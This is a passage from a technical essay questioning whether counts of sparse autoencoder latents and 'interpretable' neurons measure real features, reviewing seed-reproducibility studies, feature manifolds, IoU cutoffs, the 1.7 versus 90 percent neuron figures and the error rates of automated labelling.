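However, the 45 percent that the meta-SAE left unexplained may include what the model needs to tell Einstein from other famous German scientists. The Einstein latent could be partly a compound and partly a feature in its own right. Also, 2,304 is not the number of atoms. The researchers chose it, just as they chose 49,152, and they did not test whether the meta-latents break down further.

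Composition also makes Bussmann and Leask's count less reliable, even though it excludes duplicates using a similarity cutoff of 0.7. A latent that adds two perpendicular directions in equal parts has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to each, so the procedure would narrowly reject it. A latent that adds three has a similarity of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each and would be counted. Some of their 40,200 latents may therefore be combinations of others.

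### Agreement between training runs

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If there were one correct set of features and SAEs reliably found it, changing the seed would change only the order of the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

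They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, using the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both pairings. Only 42 percent of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30 percent were.

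Training more SAEs continued to produce new latents. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Across the nine SAEs, that is more than 100,000 unmatched latents, about three times the size of any one dictionary. Many looked meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other SAE has an unrelated label. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew. If that trend continues, the larger dictionaries behind the headline counts would overlap even less.

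Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that agreement between runs should be a standard test of SAEs, and they measure it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of n latents with directions a_i and a′_j, it is:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(a_i, a′_j)| over all one-to-one pairings

A value of 1 means the two dictionaries are the same apart from order, scale and sign. Song and colleagues reached 0.80 on Pythia 160M with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents.

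This conflicts less with the 42 percent figure than it seems to. An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 percent of latents have a match, and Paulo and Belrose define a match strictly. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, studied a different location in the model, and chose the training settings that gave the best agreement. Their result therefore shows what tuning can achieve, not how reproducible a typical published dictionary is. The 94 percent agreement that Leask and colleagues found came from smaller dictionaries of an older design, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable.

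How closely latents match across training runs depends heavily on how often they fire. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent latents and 0.51 for the rarest. Larger dictionaries tend to add latents for rarer things, so the latents that raise the count are probably the least likely to reappear in another run.

In Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, PW-MCC was close to 0.97 when the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, 0.77 with 160 latents for 80 features, and 0.60 with 80 latents for 800 features. Training SAEs of many sizes and finding the size at which they agree best might therefore reveal the true number of features in such data, but it is unlikely to work on a language model, because features in text differ enormously in frequency. When the artificial features did too, common ones took a disproportionate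 share of the latents. One dictionary can therefore have too many latents for some features and too few for others, so no single size is right for all of them.

Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that two dictionaries must match, apart from order and scale, if they reconstruct varied enough data perfectly and meet certain sparsity conditions. Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly. More importantly for counting, the theorem compares dictionaries of equal size, so it could show that there is one correct list of 16,384 latents but not that 16,384 is the correct number.

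The most detailed study of seeds so far partly supports both sides. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent were stable and 10 percent unstable. With much longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent.

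Removing some of the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This is good evidence that SAEs recover something real about the model. But the number of stable latents also depends on the SAE, so it can't be taken as the true number of features, or even as a minimum. The last column below is calculated from the stable shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report for the same layer and dictionary size.

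| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable | Number of stable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% | about 13,300 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% | about 10,100 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% | about 8,600 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% | about 8,200 |

The SAE with the most stable latents has the worst reconstruction, so a high stable count doesn't mean an SAE has captured more of the model. The studies also disagree about which design is more consistent, since Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the penalized design. They suggest that many latents in their penalized SAE hardly ever fired, which lowered its average.

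The unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but as a group they occupy much the same subspace in every run, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. The latents for those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time.

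### Features with several dimensions

Some concepts seem to occupy a whole plane or curved surface. Language models represent the days of the week, for instance, as points around a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar manifolds (roughly, smooth curves or surfaces) for temperature, age and color in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the model's predictions changed gradually too. One could reasonably count the circle as one feature (the day), two (the dimensions of its plane) or seven (the days), and an SAE may use some other number.

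The sparsity penalty is part of the reason. Take a circle of radius 1, and give an SAE four latents that point up, down, left and right. It can reconstruct every point exactly, but a point halfway between up and right needs both latents at strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A fifth latent that points straight at it needs a strength of only 1. With N evenly spaced latents and exact reconstruction, the average total is (N/π) tan(π/N), which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for twenty-four. The average keeps falling toward 1 as N grows, so adding latents always lowers the penalty, but by less each time.

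Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and saw them divide it among 4, 8 and 24 latents. The loss kept falling until there were dozens. They then asked what this would do to a large dictionary. In their model, an SAE distributes its latents so as to minimize

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

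where p_i is how often feature i occurs, n_i is the number of latents it gets, and L_i is the loss that remains on that feature. An ordinary one-dimensional feature needs only one latent, so if all features are like that, N latents find the N most common features. A manifold can keep absorbing latents. If it is common enough, a further latent there lowers the total loss more than a first latent for some rare feature would. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold of this kind and all the others were ordinary. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

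Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points in another of their experiments also varied in their distance from the center, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape ever more finely, and the loss levelled off early. If features in language models vary in the same way, the problem may be small.

Bhalla and colleagues' evidence from Llama suggests that real SAEs fragment manifolds, though not necessarily on that scale. They trained SAEs of five designs and found that reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. To represent years, for example, most of the SAEs used some latents that fire on a particular final digit and others that carry information about the decade. They argue that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents partly because there are many equally valid ways to divide a manifold.

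The number of latents per feature can also change greatly when the features stay the same. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) generated artificial activations from features whose subspaces they knew. They counted how many latents accounted for 90 percent of an SAE's contribution (measured in squared length) to each subspace. A 16-dimensional feature took 31.8 latents on average with an L0 of 64, but 646.8 with an L0 of 32, where the reconstruction was also worse. Four-dimensional features took about eight in both cases.

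Their explanation is geometric. Suppose that a feature has d dimensions and that an SAE can use at most k latents for it at a time. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough to reconstruct it exactly. If k is smaller, the number of directions needed is at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activation, ε is the largest error allowed, and C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For d = 16 and k = 4, the exponent is 3, so halving the allowed error multiplies this minimum by eight. The number of latents has no upper limit as the error shrinks, even though there is still only one feature.

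Dalili and Mahdavi instead make groups of latents the basic unit, so that one group can hold a whole subspace. Their GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six directions each. It shows less absorption than ordinary SAEs, but its reconstruction is slightly worse. Counting groups doesn't settle how many features there are, either. For example, one group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which most people would call four concepts.

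### The strong feature hypothesis

These results are all about SAEs, so a model could still have a canonical set of features that SAEs are bad at finding. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists. Supporters of the idea hope to find features like those in Till's working definition, where a true feature is a direction that stands for one reasonably clear thing, affects the model's output in an understandable way, and is not a mixture of other such directions.

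In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, separates two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak version, which Smith considers well supported, is that many features are directions. Smith doubts the strong version, which is that essentially all features are directions, so that any mechanism in the model can be usefully broken down into them. Finding many features that are directions is not strong evidence for the strong version.

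Only the strong version implies that a model has a total number of features. If only the weak version is true, researchers could keep finding real features for years, but no number of them would make up the whole model.

In the comments under the post, Smith explains that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions would be evidence against the strong hypothesis, but that people could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which Smith calls "a common move". Circles, for example, count against the hypothesis if a feature has to be a single direction, but not if it can be a subspace or a manifold. The broader definition is sensible, and both Michaud and colleagues and Dalili and Mahdavi adopt a version of it. But anyone who adopts it can no longer treat the number of latents as the number of features.

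### Choosing a size anyway

Some dictionary sizes may still be better than others, even if none is correct. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of error. This is an application of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which researchers in signal processing had already used for choosing dictionary sizes, as in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). The idea is to imagine sending the activations to someone who already has the decoder. The number of bits per token is at most about

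L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits needed for the strength of one active latent. The logarithm is the cost of specifying which latent is active.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied by B where their formula adds it, and the formula gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, but the comparison favors it because only its reconstruction is imperfect.

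Unlike the sparsity penalty, this criterion penalizes larger dictionaries. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit for each active latent, so it is worthwhile only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62 or below with no increase in error. The criterion can also be used to decide whether a combination of features should have its own latent. Suppose two features each occur on 10 percent of tokens. If they are independent, encoding them with separate latents takes 0.94 bits per token, and adding a third latent for the combination raises this to 0.95. If they occur together on 8 percent of tokens, the third latent lowers it from 0.94 to 0.69. Sparsity alone would favor the third latent in both cases.

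Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description came from a medium-sized dictionary whose latents looked like pen strokes. Latents in larger dictionaries resembled whole digits, and those in smaller ones represented small fragments. Strokes are a sensible result, but the method requires training many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. The best size also depends on how much error the researcher allows. Researchers can therefore use MDL to choose a dictionary size for a given purpose, but not to determine how many features the model has.

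Others would choose the number of latents to suit the task. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever works best. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), similarly recommends presenting the latents as one valid approximation among several. On this view, a dictionary of 16,000 latents may be better than one of a million for some tasks and worse for others, so a larger number isn't an achievement in itself.

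Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement between runs can't be achieved, but they think the pragmatic view can make people too relaxed about instability. They consider latents from a single run fine for exploration, but think a claim that a model is safe shouldn't depend on latents that might disappear when someone retrains the SAE with a different seed.

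## Where the line is drawn between interpretable and not

Treating a rising count as progress also assumes that people who call a unit interpretable apply a fixed and sound standard. But interpretability is a matter of degree. A unit may fit its label almost every time it fires strongly, but only a quarter of the time when it fires weakly. To count interpretable units, researchers have to classify each one as interpretable or not, which means deciding which activations to examine, what counts as one concept, who judges, and what score is good enough.

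Any one of these decisions can change whether a unit counts as interpretable. For example, one Inception v1 neuron fires on both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Anyone who accepts that V shape as a concept can add one to their count of interpretable neurons, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

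### Overlap with a labelled concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, proposed a standard for image models that a computer can apply without a human judge. They started from a collection of images called Broden, which has labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The units were channels in the network's convolutional layers, each of which produces a map of how strongly it responds to every part of an image. Bau and colleagues gave each unit its own threshold, so that it counted as active at only 0.5 percent of locations across the whole collection. They then compared the active area with the area of each concept:

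IoU = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and both the intersection and the union are totals over all the images with the relevant kind of label. A score of 1 means the unit and the concept always coincide, and 0 means they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU with some concept was above 0.04, and it was named after the concept with which it had the highest IoU.

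This requires little overlap. If the unit's active area and the concept's area are the same size, and a share s of each lies inside the other, then IoU = s / (2 − s). Each cutoff therefore requires the following overlap.

| IoU cutoff | Overlap needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 7.7% |
| 0.10 | 18.2% |
| 0.20 | 33.3% |
| 0.50 | 66.7% |

Raising the cutoff can only lower the count, and would remove units that sound like clear successes. For example, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a unit that locates airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, which would fail a cutoff of 0.10. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the 0.04 cutoff as "surprisingly low" and unexplained, and adds that only a small fraction of units pass it even in ResNet, the most interpretable network that Bau and colleagues tested.

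A reliable detector can still have a low IoU. A unit that fires only on the noses of airplanes would reliably indicate an airplane but miss most of its area. The 0.5 percent limit on the active area also keeps scores low. If a color covers a quarter of all the pixels in Broden, no unit can score above about 0.02 for it, because the unit may mark only 0.5 percent of the area and the union is at least 25 percent. Even a unit that fired only on that color would fall below the 0.04 cutoff. Readers therefore can't judge whether the cutoff is lenient or strict without knowing how the researchers chose the active area.

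In this method, whether a unit counts as interpretable depends on the list of labels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for a concept missing from Broden will score badly, and they compared their automatic labels with human descriptions. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, human raters agreed with human-written descriptions of 194 of the 256 units. For these units, a second group of raters accepted 91 percent of the human descriptions and 71 percent of the automatic ones. In the first layer, the figures were 82 percent and 37 percent. The automatic descriptions did worse there because Broden has too few simple colors and textures to describe what those units respond to.

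A shorter list of concepts makes the problem worse. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the method to chest X-rays with eight diseases as the only concepts. In that study, a unit that tracked ribs perfectly would not count as a detector.

Researchers must also decide whether to count units or concepts, since several units can match the same concept. Bau and colleagues count each layer's "unique detectors", the different concepts that at least one unit matches. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses the 0.04 cutoff, and reports one analysis of an image model that found 407 interpretable detectors but only 269 different concepts. Using 407 as the number of concepts would overstate the total by about half.

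### Strong and weak activations

For language models, the choice of which activations to examine matters at least as much as the cutoff. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who reads only the passages that activate them most strongly, because the unrelated passages appear at weaker activations.

SAE latents have weak activations too. One of Bricken and colleagues' best examples is a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text. Arabic script accounts for 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is 25 percent when the latent is barely active and 98 percent when its activation is above 5. If 90 percent of a latent's firings had to fit its label, this latent would fail when all its activations are counted but pass when only those above 5 are.

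A good reason to give strong activations more weight is that they usually affect the model's predictions more. Tigges and colleagues found that the neurons in a recent Qwen model exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But a researcher who ignores weak activations for this reason should say so next to the count, since ignoring them will usually raise the share of units that pass.

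Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of each unit's activations, dividing it into 11 equal intervals from zero to the maximum. One of the authors scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The 14-point rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how well the unit's activations and its effects on the output fitted the explanation, and how specific the explanation was. The authors considered a score above 8 "quite interpretable", but they call this line very subjective.

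The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median interval for a latent scored 12. The pass mark of 8 is subjective, but any pass mark from 1 to 12 would separate the typical latent from the typical neuron, so the result is about as strong as a comparison by a single rater can be. However, the share of latents that pass could change a great deal between a pass mark of 5 and one of 11.

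That share also depends on which latents the researchers left out. Before scoring, they excluded 168 of the 4,096 latents as dead and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. They had the impression that almost none of these very rare latents were interpretable. So even if all the remaining 3,636 had passed, only about 89 percent of the whole dictionary would have been interpretable.

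Hand scoring is slow, so OpenAI tried to automate it in 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and a model scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share at about 1.7 percent "by our most generous measure", or roughly 5,200 neurons, about five times as many. OpenAI also found that most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting.

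These figures are low even though the selection of text was fairly forgiving. Bricken and colleagues point out that OpenAI scored explanations on a mix of random passages and the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. For a unit that rarely fires, this mostly tests whether an explanation separates strong firing from no firing. OpenAI says only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior, according to GPT-4.

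*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to the same explanations. The first checked whether a neuron fires on all the text that refers to the concept in its explanation, and only on that text. The second checked whether the model uses the neuron to represent that concept, by testing whether intervening on the neuron has the effect the explanation implies. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Requiring neurons to pass these tests would have brought the count far below 1,000.

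### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata compares the 1.7 percent from 2023 with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in which roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and only about 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

Splitting neurons into positive and negative poles matters for Qwen3 because neurons in newer models like it multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly positive on some text and strongly negative on other text. The split would hardly matter for GPT-2, where a neuron's activation can be large only in the positive direction.

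The two figures differ in more than their dates.

| | 1.7 percent | About 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
| Tool | Short explanations by GPT-4 | Newer tools for auditing neurons |
| Unit | Whole neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Criterion | An explanation predicts the activations well enough | The pole has one main job |

The model, tool, unit and criterion all changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent can't be attributed to any one of them. Cammarata credits both better tools and modern models. Researchers could separate these two effects by running the 2023 scoring on Qwen3-32B or the new audit on GPT-2.

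The standard is easier to meet when the unit is a pole, meaning the positive or negative side of a neuron, rather than the whole neuron. A neuron that fires on Colorado when positive and on cooking when negative has two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles has only one. Counting poles is reasonable, because a neuron pushes the model's output in opposite directions when positive and when negative. If every neuron has two poles and 10 percent of poles fail, then 10 to 20 percent of neurons have at least one pole that fails, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail. The other 80 to 90 percent have a single main job on each side, and many of them may still have two jobs in total.

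The change of criterion probably matters more, because a pole can have one recognizable function even if nobody can write a short sentence that predicts its activations well. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a neuron's behavior might be too complex to describe succinctly.

Where the line falls also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that many neurons grow by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds uses related to those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who knew the neuron's history would probably call this one job, while someone who read only the passages where it fires most strongly might call it two. Another neuron, for the Titanic, fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. One of Cammarata's tools labeled these "unrelated jobs",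 but the tool used only the text before each firing, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

In a note on the 90 percent figure, Cammarata writes that the share depends on how one treats weak activations, how deep the layer is and what one counts as "one thing". For strong activations alone, he estimates that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were relatively small. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and he thinks it matters much more why different things share a neuron. He had removed the number from a draft, but restored it as a rough indication because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one.

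That is a sensible position, but the 90 percent figure has spread more widely than the note. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai, whose first post disputed Goodfire's sparsity figures, announced that a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim would come next.

Other critics object to what people infer from the figure. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because Hilton's is a share of the workings and Cammarata's is a share of the parts. Researchers might be able to identify nearly every part of a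 model without knowing how the model works.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these standards rely mainly on what makes a unit fire. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1 percent instead measures how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once. That figure seems hard to reconcile with years of reports that neurons respond to unrelated things.

The difference is mainly due to how a neuron works. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Many kinds of text can strongly activate a neuron, but the vector is always the same, so the neuron still does only one thing to the output.

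A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds the name "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it responds to hacking tools and the Bible, but it supplies the same name both times. An automatic description of when it fires, of the kind that much earlier research relied on, doesn't mention John.

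The 1 percent is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it includes only cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would never add to the 1 percent, because its activation can't be both on the same token. The finding therefore doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons have a single role, and it can't confirm or refute Cammarata's 90 percent.

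Looking only at inputs can also make a neuron seem better understood than it is. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. The explanation "fires on periods" would score well in either case without identifying the neuron's function.

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group its firings into "modes" by the role they play. Most of the neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Others are genuinely polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept. Grouping firings by role doesn't remove that choice, and it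 also requires deciding how small a second mode must be before it no longer matters.

### Holding the standard fixed

A rough share is still useful for comparing models. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cutoff changed the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* makes a similar point about its X-ray models, treating the comparison between them as what matters. On this view, a count isn't very informative alone, but counts made by the same method show which model has more interpretable features.

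Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of one layer in AlexNet, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry the same information, and a network that reverses the rotation performs exactly as well. With the same images, labels and cutoff, the number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent. Concepts therefore don't appear equally in every direction, and the individual units are special in some way. The size of the drop might well change with a cutoff other than 0.04, but the choice of cutoff is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

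Bau and colleagues also widened the last convolutional layer. Going from 256 to 768 units gave the network many more unique detectors, but going to 1,024 and 2,048 units added few more. This count of distinct concepts levelled off as units were added, which a dictionary's size can't do because it is itself the number of units. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network may have reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that more concepts weren't useful for its task. The fixed list of labels may also have contributed.

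A fixed cutoff can still mislead when scores are spread differently. Suppose 30 percent of the units in one network have an IoU of 0.05, 15 percent of the units in another have an IoU of 0.3, and the rest in both have an IoU of zero. The first network has the larger share of interpretable units at a cutoff of 0.04, but the second has the larger share at 0.10. The stable order that Bau and colleagues found may not hold for networks they didn't test, so researchers with other models need to check it again, preferably by publishing the whole distribution of scores. Comparisons also require a fixed standard, which the best-known ones between laboratories, and between 2023 and 2026, don't have.

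All these standards also require somebody to recognize the concept. OpenAI notes that a neuron could represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no words for. Such a unit would count as uninterpretable even if it did one thing perfectly consistently. Counts can therefore be too low as well as too high, and they can rise when the judges learn more, even if the model and the dictionary stay the same. For example, a rater who didn't know how base64 works would have seen no pattern in Bricken and colleagues' third base64 latent and counted one fewer interpretable latent in the same dictionary.

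## How labels are made and how often they are wrong

A researcher can judge a few hundred units by reading passages, but not 12 million latents. For a dictionary that large, a language model has to write the labels, and a language model usually checks them too. Researchers call this automated interpretation. Any count of labelled latents includes the labeller's mistakes, and the checks don't catch all of them.

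Labels cost much less to write than to check. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that its open-source pipeline would label a million latents for $200. Checking those labels with detection, one of the tests explained below, would cost nearly $6,000.

### From passages to a score

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model and its SAE over a large sample of text and record where each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
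2. They show a language model some passages on which the latent fires, with marks around the firing tokens, and ask for a short label. In this case Llama 3.1 70B read 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent.
3. They give the label to a scorer, which is also a language model, and ask it to predict where the latent fires in other passages.
4. They compare the predictions with the real activations, which gives the label a score.

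A latent can't get a label if it never fires in the sampled text, so the choice of text affects the count. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent never fired in Paulo and colleagues' sample, compared with only 1 percent in text closer to the SAE's training data.

A labeller given only the passages that activate a latent most strongly tends to write a precise label that doesn't cover weaker activations. If it is given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it sometimes writes a label too broad to mean much.

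OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 neurons used simulation scoring, in which the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations:

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ(a_t − ā)² × Σ(s_t − s̄)² )

Here a_t is the real activation at token t, s_t is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means they are unrelated. Strong activations have the most influence because they are furthest from the average.

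Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, which need only yes-or-no answers. The table gives their cost estimates for Llama 3.1 70B with 100 passages per latent, and the rank correlation of each score with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | The scorer's task | What it rewards | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
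| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | Locating the strongest activations | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages on which the latent fires | Describing the right kind of passage, even if the label doesn't identify the token | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens fit the label | Naming the right tokens, even if the label omits the context they need | 0.69 | $676 |

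Detection and fuzzing usually give equal weight to passages where the latent fires and passages where it doesn't, so guessing scores 50 percent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that if a test instead depends mostly on how many of the firings a label covers, broad labels can score well even when they are inaccurate.

### Wrong firings and missed cases

A latent can fire on text that doesn't fit its label, or fail to fire on text that does. Some tests check only for the first problem. To measure what they call specificity, Templeton and colleagues took a few latents with straightforward meanings and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each label fitted the text on which the latent fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The ratings don't measure missed cases, because Opus read only text on which the latent was active.

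Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured missed cases directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to the text that normally activates it. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten similar new ones. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activate the latent. The method uses no label, so a bad label can't lower the score.

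To check whether GPT-4.1-mini's passages were really similar to the originals, the researchers had people compare them without knowing where each came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be genuine.

In one Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the 2,061 latents tested had an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. A count of high-scoring latents would include all 82.

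Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The larger dictionaries have 16 times as many latents, but the average latent in them misses about twice as many cases. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, which is meant to reduce absorption, a cause of low sensitivity.

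These averages cover only fairly common and simple latents. Tian and colleagues left out any latent that fired too rarely to provide 15 passages, or that often stopped firing when they shortened its passages. These criteria excluded about half of the latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79 percent in the million-latent ones. The decline remained when they controlled for how often latents fire, but the study provides little evidence about the rarer latents that make up much of a large dictionary.

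### A rare latent and a score of 95 percent

Even a label with a high score can be a poor guide to where a latent fires in ordinary text. Suppose that a latent fires on 1 passage in 100,000, and that a scorer using its label is right 95 percent of the time, both on passages where the latent fires and on passages where it doesn't. Ten million passages would give these results:

| | Latent fires | Latent doesn't fire |
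| --- | --- | --- |
| Total passages | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Label predicts firing | 95 | 499,995 |
| Label predicts no firing | 5 | 9,499,905 |

The label wrongly flags about 5,000 passages for every passage on which the latent fires. But on a balanced test, with 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it doesn't, the label would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 5, for a score of 95 percent.

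The latent in this example isn't unusually rare. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical SAE latent activates on fewer than 1 in 10,000 passages. For half of the label's flags in the example to be right, the label could wrongly flag only about 1 non-firing passage in 100,000. Paulo and colleagues tested 100 non-firing passages per latent, far too few to establish an error rate that low. A label that wrongly flags 1 non-firing passage in 1,000 would have a 90 percent chance of getting all 100 right, but in the example it would still flag about 100 wrong passages for each real firing.

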